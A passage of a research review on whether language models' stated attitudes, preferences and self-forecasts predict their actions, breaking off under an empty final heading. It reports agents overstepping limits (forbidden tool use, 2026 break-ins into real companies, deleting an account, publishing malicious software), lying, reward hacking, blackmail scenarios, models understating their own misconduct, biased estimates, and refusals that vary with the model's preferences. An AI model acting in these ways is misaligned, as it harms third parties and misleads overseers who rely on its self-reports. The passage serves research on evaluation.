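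Jung and colleagues first checked the tests' reliability. When they reworded the items, most models changed their answers about as often as 144 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options should have made no difference, but Qwen2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism test. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers when the order changed and all of them when only a punctuation mark changed, as would a model that always picked the same number. The researchers call the overall reliability moderate.

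The scores correlated with each other roughly as they do in people. Sexism correlated 0.53 with racism, respect for authority correlated 0.43 with patronising sexism, and concern for fairness correlated −0.28 with hostile sexism. With 17 models, only the correlation between sexism and racism is statistically significant.

The researchers then gave 16 of the models a related task for each test:

| Test | Task | Behaviour score | Correlation with the test |
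| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexism | Write reference letters for 24 men and 24 women | Use of gender-stereotyped words | Negative |
| Racism | Recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities to Black and white users | How much better-off the white users' neighbourhoods are | Negative |
| Morality | Advise on 227 dilemmas | Share of advice that fits each moral value | Weakly positive or negative |

Jung and colleagues call the two negative correlations "moderate-to-strong" in one place and "weak-to-strong" in another. Taken at face value, the correlations imply that a company choosing the model with the lowest racism score would tend to get one of the models that discriminate most.

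### What the tasks measured

In the housing task, a user gives their race and asks for five neighbourhoods from a list of 20. Each neighbourhood has an "opportunity index", the sum of seven standardised statistics such as income and unemployment. A model's score is the average index of the neighbourhoods it recommends to white users minus the average for Black users, so 0 means equal treatment. The gap mostly grew with model size:

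| Family | Gap, from the smallest to the largest model |
| --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) | 0.01, 1.43, 2.56, 2.37 |
| Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72 billion) | 0.86, 1.83, 2.66, 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) | 2.34, 2.41 |
| Mistral (7 and 123 billion) | 1.20, 2.13 |

Across the 14 open models, the rank correlation between size and the gap is about 0.79. A likely reason is that steering people by race requires some information about the neighbourhoods, and small models contain less of it. Larger models in the same family also tended to score lower on the racism test. Size could therefore produce the negative correlation between racism scores and the gap, even if test answers and recommendations have no direct link. The correlation might disappear among models of similar size.

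The size of the gaps matters more than the sign of the correlation. A low score on the racism test did not guarantee equal treatment. Every model except the smallest clearly recommended better-off neighbourhoods to white users than to Black users. Some models may have treated race as a hint about where the user would feel at home, but Black users still got worse recommendations.

The letters are a much weaker measure. For a stereotypically female category of words, the score is an odds ratio:

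OR = [w_f / (n_f − w_f)] / [w_m / (n_m − w_m)]

Here w_f and w_m are the numbers of category words in the letters for women and men, and n_f and n_m are the total word counts. For stereotypically male categories, the ratio is inverted. The final score is the average over five categories, and a score above 1 counts as sexist. The 16 models scored between 1.42 and 1.75.

However, the list of "communal" words, which count as stereotypically female, includes "him" and "her" but not "his". Suppose a model writes the same 400-word letter for Kelly and Joseph, changing only the name and pronouns. Each letter has six other communal words, such as "kind", and uses "her" or "him" as an object three times and "her" or "his" as a possessive 12 times. Kelly's letter then contains 21 communal words and Joseph's only nine, so the odds ratio is (21/379) / (9/391), or about 2.4. If the other four categories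 have a ratio of 1, the average across all five is 1.28, and the model looks sexist although it treated both candidates identically. Differences between models may partly reflect how often they write a pronoun instead of a name, so the correlation with the sexism test is very hard to interpret.

The models differed little in the moral advice they gave. For example, they all sided with authority between 23% and 34% of the time. As with Han and colleagues' repeated runs, so little variation makes any correlation difficult to find.

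The behaviour scores also show little sign of a general prejudice. The rank correlation between stereotyped letters and unequal housing advice is only about 0.10, although the sexism and racism questionnaires correlated 0.53 across models. The flaw in the letter score could hide a real relationship between the two behaviours. But the correlation between the questionnaires is not evidence of that relationship, since a model may have learned that sexist and racist statements are both unacceptable.

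### Rejecting prejudice and still discriminating

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, *PNAS*, 2025) similarly found that models that passed tests of explicit prejudice still had stereotyped associations and made discriminatory choices. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as showing that a model's associations predict its discriminatory decisions, but adds that the researchers measured both in the same session, so priming may explain part of the link. The negative correlation between fair intentions and fair sorting in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* is weaker evidence, because the scoring alone could have produced it.

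A model can reject prejudiced statements and still decide unequally because the two tests measure different things. A questionnaire measures how likely the model is to agree with a statement about a group. Discrimination is a difference between two decisions:

D = E[Y | request from group A] − E[Y | request from group B]

Y is the quality of what the user gets, such as the opportunity index of a neighbourhood, and E is the average over many replies. Developers can train a model to disagree with every racist statement without changing D, because the housing request contains no such statement. It mentions race as one detail among others, and that detail shifts the probabilities of the neighbourhood names that follow. Jung and colleagues similarly suggest that direct questions on sensitive topics trigger safety training that subtler tasks don't.

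A model also cannot detect the inequality within a conversation, because each conversation contains one user and one set of recommendations, which may look reasonable. The bias appears only when someone compares many replies to requests that are identical except for race.

Unequal treatment can also run against the usual stereotype. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which models favoured female and Black candidates in realistic hiring tests without mentioning this in their reasoning. Such a model could truthfully disagree with every item on a sexism or racism test and still favour applicants because of their sex or race.

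### From preferring a charity to recommending it

Developers have little reason to train a model out of preferring one charity to another, so its answers about charities may be more informative than its answers about race. Slama and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute tested this on five frontier models from two developers. They call the models A to E and don't identify them.

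The researchers chose 72 entities that a user might donate to and asked each model which it preferred in each of the 2,556 pairs, five times per pair. They turned the choices into ratings with the Elo method from chess, in which an entity gains more for beating a highly rated opponent than a low-rated one. They also had the models rank 36 of the entities directly. The two methods gave very similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 in every model.

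They then measured behaviour in separate conversations:

| Behaviour | Link with stated preferences |
| --- | --- |
| Recommending one of two entities for a donation | 0.94 to 0.98 in all five models |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | 0.80 to 0.91 in all five models |
| Refusing donation advice more often for less-preferred entities | 0.57 to 0.83 in all five models |
| Answering reading questions correctly when this earns money for an entity | 0.64 and 0.55 in two models, −0.24 in one, none in two |
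| Refusing reading questions more often for less-preferred entities | 0.69 in one model, −0.54 in one, no significant link in one; the other two never refused |
| Completing longer tasks with tools | No significant difference in any model |

These correlations are across entities within one model, whereas Jung and colleagues compared models with each other. The correlations show that a model's preferences predict which charity it will recommend, but not that preferences predict which of two models will give more biased advice.

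The correlations for pairwise advice are high partly because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are almost the same question. The advice agreed with the pairwise preferences at least as closely as the models' direct rankings did. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have made the models more likely to use their own preferences. If a model prefers a charity because it rates the charity as doing more good, recommending that charity is what the user asked for.

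The refusals are more troubling, because users don't know that a model's willingness to help depends on which entity they name. The models' explanations also varied with preference. When models C, D and E refused to advise on their favourite entities, they described the decision as personal in 96% to 99% of cases. For their least favourite entities, they gave this reason in 51% to 61% of cases and appealed to neutrality much more often.

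For the reading questions, the researchers told the model that a user was in a competition and would donate the prize money to a named entity. Model C's preference for the entity had a correlation of 0.64 with its accuracy, but accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least-preferred entities to 89.5% for the most-preferred. Each point in that correlation is an average over thousands of questions, which removes most of the noise. For a single question, the correlation between preference and a correct answer is about 0.005, assuming the full range of preferences covers about four standard deviations, so knowing the entity barely helps predict whether Model C will answer correctly.

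Models also differed in the direction of the effect. Model D did slightly worse for entities it preferred and refused more often when those entities stood to benefit. Nobody knows why. So even for one task, a developer would have to test each model separately. In the tasks with tools, Slama and colleagues compared only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred entities, and warn that they could have missed a small effect.

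### Preferences that affect a "random" choice

A model's preferences can also influence its answer when the user has asked for something else, which Betley and colleagues call value leakage. Their clearest test of whether stated preferences predict this leakage uses 100 leisure activities in Los Angeles, such as a hike, a hunting trip or a night at an expensive club. Each model rated the activities from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree gave the model two of the activities and asked it to pick one "completely at random".

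For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's rating and how often the model picked it was 0.82. The correlation was still 0.53 when researchers gave the model a tool that returned the current time to the microsecond, which it could have used to choose randomly. The model often checked the time before deciding which digits would stand for which activity. With a coin-flipping tool, the correlation fell to 0.14, probably because heads naturally stands for the first of two numbered options.

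Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting, although both were biased at lower ones. The bias in the other models may be partly benevolent, even though it meant the friends didn't get the random choice they had asked for. Ratings of what would be good for the users correlated highly with the models' preferences, so some models may have been steering people away from risky or expensive plans. Betley and colleagues found that preferences usually explained the choices better than these ratings did, but they couldn't rule out a benevolent motive.

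The other tests in *Value Leakage* provide evidence of bias but not of prediction, because the researchers inferred the values from the behaviour itself. In one, a user asks for an accurate estimate of something obscure, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that they will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad cause if it isn't. In half the runs, the two causes are swapped. The threshold is the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side half the time. If p is the share of estimates that do, then:

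bias = 2(p − 0.5)

Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a bias of about 0.8, which means their estimates fell on the good side about 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 had a bias of only 0.16, which could mean either that it is better at keeping its values out of its estimates or that it values the donation less. Moral values may not fully explain the bias, which was at or near its highest when the only consequence was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked.

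Asking a model whether it is biased would not have helped much. In one case, an estimate below 40 million would favor the good cause. In its reasoning, the text it writes before answering, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised the number down in several steps while describing it as its honest estimate. It then answered 36 million. Qwen models more often wrote openly that they were aiming for an estimate that favored the good cause.

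Some of the biases favoured the company that made the model. When users asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than if they named another company. In another test, a user choosing between an interesting job and a better-paid offer asked only for relevant research. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on making dull jobs more interesting in 50% of its replies when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user already worked at Anthropic. These biases were mostly small, and GPT models showed none in these two tests. The tasks also can't be used to rank developers fairly, because Betley and colleagues designed most of them by trying them on Claude first.

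### Preferences as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they care about, as people often do. They had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes in four areas: saving people of different nationalities, saving people of different religions, saving animals of different species, and political policies. They used these choices to estimate how much each model valued each outcome. The estimates correctly predicted 94% of the choices they had held back for checking, so the preferences were very consistent.

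The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each task, the researchers compared a text written for an outcome the model ranked highly with one written for an outcome it ranked low. Three language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes.

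| Comparison | How often the first text won | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort worked in 25. The models could therefore write better texts and the judges could notice, although the judges partly rewarded length. Larger differences in preference produced no detectable effect either, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. An effect of a percentage point or two is still possible, and Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the strongest models available.

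The last row of the table shows that models wrote worse texts when the sponsor would fund something harmful, even after the researchers had removed refusals. Zhou and Ackerman chose the harmful causes without measuring any model's preferences, but developers had probably trained the models to oppose such causes. So knowing about a model's training was enough to predict this effect, whereas the detailed ranking of outcomes did not predict the quality of the texts.

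These results are consistent with the giraffe experiment, where a model could bring about the better outcome by writing one number instead of another. In the competition, it had to write a better essay, and the goal of saving pandas gives no guidance on how to do that. In one exploratory test in *Value Leakage*, models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which suggests that effort can depend on values. That result may differ because the recipient was part of the task itself.

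### Forced choices and open answers

The measured gap between stated preferences and revealed ones (those inferred from behaviour) depends on the format of both. A forced choice shows which option a model leans towards, but it can make a weak preference look strong. In the kind of model that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to their data, the probability of choosing option i over option j is:

P(i over j) = Φ((u_i − u_j) / s)

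Here u_i and u_j are the values of the two options, s is the amount of random variation in the choices, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If the options differ by 0.2 and s is 0.1, the model chooses the higher-valued one 98% of the time. With the same difference and an s of 1, it does so 58% of the time. A model can therefore choose one option almost every time when the difference in value is small, if s is also very small.

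A slight preference can decide every forced choice but have little effect on open answers. For example, a model that slightly prefers one charity to another might name it every time when forced to choose. If asked to divide $100,000 between them, the same model might suggest $52,000 and $48,000, and in an ordinary conversation it might describe both and leave the decision to the user. A researcher would find a large gap between the model's words and behaviour when comparing the forced choice with the conversation, but no gap when using forced choices for both.

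Rank correlations don't show this difference, because they depend only on the order of the options. The correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 for dividing the money show that models gave more to the entities they preferred, but not how much more.

Forced formats also hide refusals. To get usable answers, Slama and colleagues made the models begin their replies with a statement that they would comply. Without this statement, 37% of Model D's donation questions still had no usable answer after 100 attempts. Model D's preferences almost perfectly predict the advice it is made to give, but an ordinary user would often get no advice.

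Open formats can change which values a model acts on, as well as how strongly. According to Slama and colleagues, *Generative value conflicts reveal LLM priorities* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models put less weight on protecting people and more on personal values such as autonomy when they answered in their own words. Format also complicates prejudice tests. Jung and colleagues compared ratings on a numbered scale with letters and advice, so their low correlations reflect both a difference between attitude and conduct and a difference in format. To separate these, researchers would have to measure the attitude and the decision in both formats.

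### How much does closeness explain?

People's answers to questions that closely match an act predict it better than their answers to questions about a broad attitude. Much of the evidence on language models fits this pattern. In Slama and colleagues' study, the link between preferences and behaviour was strongest when the behaviour was another choice between the same entities, weaker when it was a refusal, and small or inconsistent when the entity merely profited from a correct answer. GPT-5.5's ratings of leisure activities predicted its choices between those same activities. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition, the preferred outcome was unrelated to the content of the essay, and preferences did not predict behaviour.

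Closeness can't explain all the results, though. Models C and D had the same task and the same kind of preferences, yet the effects were in opposite directions. The morality test and the moral dilemmas concern the same five values, but test scores were hardly related to the advice given on the dilemmas.

The comparison between prejudice scores and stated preferences is also uneven. The successful tests of preferences compared 72 charities or 100 activities within one model, whose stated preferences for them varied greatly. The failed tests of prejudice scores compared 16 models that had mostly learned to reject the same statements. If Slama and colleagues had correlated five models' average stated preference for charities with the amount of money each recommended giving, they might have found no correlation either. Nobody has yet shown that stated preferences can identify the more biased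 of two models.

For now, a model's preferences between named options are a good guide to which one it will recommend, and sometimes to which one it will pick when it should be neutral. These preferences don't reliably predict how well it will do a job. Low scores for sexism or racism are not evidence that a model treats people equally.

Prejudice tests might not predict biased decisions any better if their questions were closer to the decisions themselves. The equivalent of asking a model which charity it prefers would be asking whether it would rather send a white or a Black renter to a better neighbourhood. Models have almost certainly learned to answer that they would treat both the same, and that answer would have been wrong for most of the models in Jung and colleagues' study.

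## Do self-descriptions predict harmful actions by AI agents?

An AI agent with tools can do more direct damage than a chatbot that gives biased advice. It can delete records, leak files or break into someone's computer. Nobody seems to have published a study that gives a questionnaire to several dozen unaltered models, runs each one as an agent in situations where it could do harm, and compares the scores with the agents' actions. Such a study could show whether trait profiles predict harmful actions. Experiments that gave agents personas are not a substitute, because they changed traits instead of measuring them.

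The closest research, Jaipersaud and Creager's *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), studies conflicts between an assigned goal and avoiding harm. It presents the same conflict in several formats, from a short forced choice to a simulated environment with tools. One measure is how well a preference, read from the probabilities of the model's answer tokens, carries over into a harmful tool call. When rates of harm are low, another measure separates refusals from responses that never settle the conflict, since an agent that gets stuck can look as safe as one that refuses. But these preferences are much more specific than a trait, because they concern the same conflict that the agent then faces.

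In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar simply ask models how often they would misbehave and then check.

### Four tests of harmful conduct

Blandfort and Pawar compared forecasts with behaviour in nine evaluations. Five cover unequal treatment of applicants, giving in to users, general knowledge, and two aspects of how an airline's customer service agent handles forbidden requests. The other four test conduct that most people would call harmful or dishonest.

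*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), the most elaborate of these tests, has 979 scenarios about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (a model copying, modifying or deploying itself without human oversight). Each scenario gives an agent a task and two simulated tools, either of which could complete it. The researchers warn the agent not to use one of the tools and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool then returns an error every time, while messages put the agent under growing pressure, for example from a deadline or a shortage of money. Calling the forbidden tool counts as harm.

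Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the forbidden tool 79% of the time. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the tool a harmless name but left its description and the warnings unchanged. These rates don't measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because the agents in this test could only fail at their task or break the rule. But they show that an agent's behavior can depend heavily on details, such as a tool's name, that no general question about caution would mention.

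MASK measures lying. Researchers first find out what a model believes by asking it neutrally, then add a system prompt that pressures it to claim the opposite. They count it as a lie if the model contradicts its earlier answer.

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of a task. In this test, the model takes a multiple-choice exam that shows how many points each option earns. On some questions, the model believes the option with the most points is wrong, and choosing it counts as a hack. This is the mildest of the four tests, because a model could reasonably take the points as a sign of what the examiner wants.

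The last test, agentic misalignment, uses scenarios that Anthropic wrote. An agent with access to a company's emails learns, for example, that someone plans to replace it or that its goal conflicts with the company's. The harmful acts are blackmail, leaking secrets and letting a person die.

### From a question to a correlation

The study tested 12 model configurations: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar illustrate their method with Llama 3.3 70B and the test of whether a model gives in to users, which has the simplest set-up.

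Each condition in this test covers one academic subject. The model answers 20 multiple-choice questions on the subject, and after each answer the user insists that a different option is correct. The rate is the share of correct answers that the model abandons. For example, a model that gets 16 answers right and abandons four of them has a rate of 25%.

In the simplest forecast, the model reads a description of the situation and a question that begins "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you". Llama answered 0%, both for itself and for a capable AI assistant. In a more informative version, the model reads each of the 20 questions along with the user's objection and forecasts its reaction to each one. The average of these forecasts is its forecast for the subject.

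The researchers repeat this for every subject and correlate the forecasts with the measured rates. Llama's direct answers gave the same forecast for every subject, which leaves the correlation undefined, and the researchers score such cases as zero. Llama's forecasts after seeing the exact questions had a correlation of 0.20. The average behaviour of the other models, calculated without asking Llama anything, had a higher correlation of 0.37.

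The other tests work the same way but use different conditions. In PropensityBench, a condition is one scenario run under each of the six kinds of pressure, so a model that used the forbidden tool in three of the six runs would have a rate of 50%.

### Forecasts about nobody in particular

The table shows the average correlations for the four tests of harmful conduct and for all nine evaluations:

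| Source of the forecast | PropensityBench | MASK | Reward hacking | Agentic misalignment | All nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, from the exact items | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
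| The model, about AI agents in general, from the exact items | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, from the exact items | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Average behaviour of other models | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

A model's direct statements about itself were almost useless for predicting its actions. Even after it had seen the exact items, its forecasts about itself explained only about 6% of the variation between conditions. Asking it about AI agents in general, again with the exact items, worked slightly better, but the difference across all nine evaluations could be due to chance. The general question predicted better on all four tests of harmful conduct, averaging 0.36 compared with 0.18 for the question about itself, but this comparison was not planned in advance.

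Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did. Part of this advantage probably comes from averaging the other models' answers, which removes the quirks of any single model. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers had an average correlation of 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of every other model, so they predicted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own.

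Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models' self-descriptions express a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which the models probably learned from text about AI assistants. Two further results support this. When given records of a model's past conduct, whether their own or another's, models predicted their own behaviour no better than the other model's. The frontier models' self-reports were also not detectably more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

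Perhaps the models had little to know about themselves because they all behave alike. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation across conditions is specific to one model:

share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²

Here r_pool is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of the others, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share is only about 0.10 for reward hacking, which nearly every model tends to do on the same questions, so even perfect self-knowledge would add little. For PropensityBench the share is about 0.62, but the models' self-descriptions predicted behaviour no better there. On the test of whether the airline agent breaks company policy, the share is about 0.97, and even the average behaviour of other models did not help predict a model's behaviour (correlation −0.09).

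Each model's correlation is based on only ten conditions in PropensityBench and nine in MASK. With ten conditions, a single model's correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant. In agentic tests, the models saw only the opening of the scenario, so some of their errors may come from the difficulty of predicting a long series of events. The researchers did fix their main predictions before scoring the final data, and nine of the 13 were correct.

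These forecasts differ from trait profiles because a questionnaire gives one agreeableness score per model, and that score can't predict in which scenarios the model is more likely to do harm. The correlations are across situations within one model, so they don't show which model is more dangerous overall. If a model gave its exact average rate of misconduct as the forecast for every situation, its forecasts would show no correlation with its behavior. For choosing between models, how high the forecasts are matters more than how they rank the situations.

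### Denial, true and false

Blandfort and Pawar measured the level with the average of forecast minus actual rate, so a negative number means that a model understated its misconduct. These are the results for forecasts from a description, in percentage points (some differences look slightly off because of rounding):

| Test | Forecast about itself | Forecast about AI agents in general | Difference |
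| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| MASK | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Agentic misalignment | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 | −32 |

The understatement was largest on PropensityBench, where every model consistently answered that it would not use the forbidden tool. The models' predictions about AI agents in general were almost as wrong, so most of the error doesn't come from models rating themselves above other agents. They seem to have underestimated how often any agent would use the tool.

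The last column shows self-flattery. Across the six evaluations in which a high rate is harmful, models predicted a misconduct rate for themselves that was 15 points lower on average than the rate they predicted for a generic agent. Models can show this gap and still predict their own behavior accurately. The gap was widest for reward hacking, where the models' forecasts about themselves were about right on average but their forecasts about other agents were off by 31 points.

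When models saw the exact items, their understatement fell to 29 points on PropensityBench and stayed at 33 on agentic misalignment, where they read the full set of emails and still predicted almost no misconduct. On MASK, they went from understating their faults to overstating them by 15 points. Models therefore play down their faults in the scenarios with the most serious consequences, but not in every test.

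PropensityBench also comes closest to comparing models. Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning and both versions of GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in the ten test scenarios, so their denials were true. The researchers left these three entries out of the figures above because a rate that is always zero cannot be correlated with anything. The other nine entries gave the same denial, which was off by an average of 42 points. Since safe and unsafe models gave the same answer, a developer could not have used it to tell them apart.

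In the agentic misalignment scenarios, five entries did no harm in 480 runs each, but this doesn't show that they never would. If the runs were independent, each entry's true rate of harm in those scenarios would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The scenarios are also public, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar had no way to detect this.

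Some experiments tested whether models were hiding what they knew. In one, a model saw a list of actions and reported only how many of them it would take, so it never had to admit to a particular one. Survey researchers use this method with people who might be ashamed of their answers. The average correlation between the models' answers and their behaviour was 0.00. One slangy prompt that described misbehaviour as normal got informative answers about PropensityBench from Llama 4 Maverick, but not from the other models.

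A small Gemini model denied more strongly that it would reward hack when the prompt explained the test more fully. It forecast an average rate of 75% when the description was vague, but 0% when the prompt said that reward hacking meant choosing the wrong answer for points. So a forecast can depend on how bad the question makes a behaviour sound, even when the behaviour is the same.

### Training a model on its own record

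If models describe their own behaviour inaccurately, developers could try to train them to do it better. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. In each training example, the model was shown a few yes-or-no questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct answer was the rate the researchers had measured.

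They tested the result on a form of response bias, measured as how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when answering "yes" expresses it than when answering "no" does. On kinds of questions absent from the training data, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's forecasts and its actual bias rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

The same parameters produce both the forecasts and the behaviour, so training a model to forecast its behaviour can also change that behaviour. Suppose a model answers "yes" 80% of the time and is trained to forecast 80%. If the training also lowers its rate to 60%, the forecast is 20 percentage points too high. The researchers could measure the new rate and train the model on that, but this might change the behaviour again. Repeating these steps makes the forecast match the behaviour only if training hardly affects the behaviour. Llama's bias moved by about 27 percentage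 points in one round of training, compared with 5 for a Gemma model.

It is less clear how badly this hurts the forecasts. The trained Llama's forecasts fitted its new behaviour (0.93) better than its old behaviour (0.74), although Blandfort and Pawar write that it partly describes the model it was before training. Only Qwen2.5 72B clearly showed the opposite pattern, with 0.85 for the new behaviour and 0.95 for the old.

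The gains were also mostly limited to tasks like those in training. In another experiment, models learned to predict a feature of their next reply, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour in the main evaluations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. The researchers' untested hypothesis is that the next reply depends on activity already present in the network when it makes the prediction, whereas a rate over many situations isn't represented in the network at any single moment.

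### Break-ins during security tests

Several models did real damage in the summer of 2026, so we can look back at what developers had published about them. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and reported three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later found a fourth. Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate case in August. In that case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions.

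Anthropic's four incidents all happened in exercises where a model has to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open:

| Model | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Tried to abort an impossible task, then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's data |
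| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted a user account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security firm's database |
| Unreleased research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company |

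In its September assessment, Anthropic called the models' conduct reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report on Mythos 5, was published on 9 June, about seven weeks before the first disclosure. Its welfare assessment, which included automated interviews with the model, described Mythos 5 as "very psychologically settled" and content with its circumstances. Nothing in that description pointed to what was later disclosed, although a contented model can still be reckless. Mythos 5 was also unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked the researchers to check them against its internal states.

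The behavioural tests in the same report gave more warning, because Mythos 5 sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in them to achieve a user's goal. But Anthropic rated its overall conduct as roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8. After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated version of the hacking exercise, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8. The earlier tests had revealed the right kind of behaviour but did not show how serious it could become. They may not count as a forecast, because the incidents happened during Anthropic's pre-release tests. Mythos 5 had probably already published the malicious software when the report came out, and nobody had noticed.

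An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has something closer to a personality profile. According to *Overview*, a summary of that model's safety report, a clinical psychiatrist held about 20 hours of sessions with it and found "relatively healthy personality organization" and "excellent reality testing", the ability to tell what is real from what isn't. Yet Anthropic had also seen the model take reckless actions, such as using low-level access to a computer to search for users' credentials. The same model can therefore have a reassuring profile and act recklessly. The psychiatrist's findings are not a failed prediction of the four incidents, however, because Mythos Preview was not involved in them.

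The very low guardedness that Claude Opus 4.6 reported on the questionnaire in Contreras's study may not have been a warning of the January incident, though it looks like one in hindsight. The trait concerns users' requests, and the human ratings didn't confirm the score. The incident also involved an early version of the model, which had tried to give up its task.

### "I would stop if it were real"

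Anthropic also questioned its models at various points in the recorded incidents, which allows a direct comparison between stated intentions and actions. The researchers asked the unreleased research model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not, but in 210 of those 225 cases it carried on anyway, usually arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it planned to do.

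The model's answer correctly described what it would do if it were certain the situation was real, but left out how rarely it would become certain. When Anthropic started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, the model backed off in every run. When Anthropic instead let it reach its own conclusion, starting from the point where it had originally recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs.

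Mythos 5 had a similar weakness. Anthropic took the outputs that the model had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to separate copies of it, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions. Asking the model whether it could tell a real network from a simulated one would therefore have produced a misleadingly positive answer.

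Changing what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings did not reliably change what it did, either. At one decision point, when given extra evidence that the network was real, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but the share of runs in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

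Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not see (27% of answers, compared with 13% for an ordinary question). The effect is modest, but it is a problem for anyone who plans to rely on interviews with a model.

In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had believed it was in a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

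## What else could predict harmful actions?

Anyone who has to decide whether to release a model needs evidence that doesn't depend on how the model describes itself. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, the behaviour of other models was a better guide than a model's own forecasts, but it can't show how a new model differs from older ones. Four other methods look more closely at the new model, at different costs:

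| Method | What researchers observe | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trait questionnaire | Ratings of general statements | A few hundred very short answers |
| Situational judgement test | Choices in described cases | Experts to write the cases |
| Preferences estimated from choices | A pattern across many choices | Often thousands of choices, and a statistical model |
| Direct sampling | Behaviour in realistic tasks | Realistic material, full replies and a judge |
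| Internal readings | Activity inside the network | Access to the network and labelled examples |

### Choices in a described case

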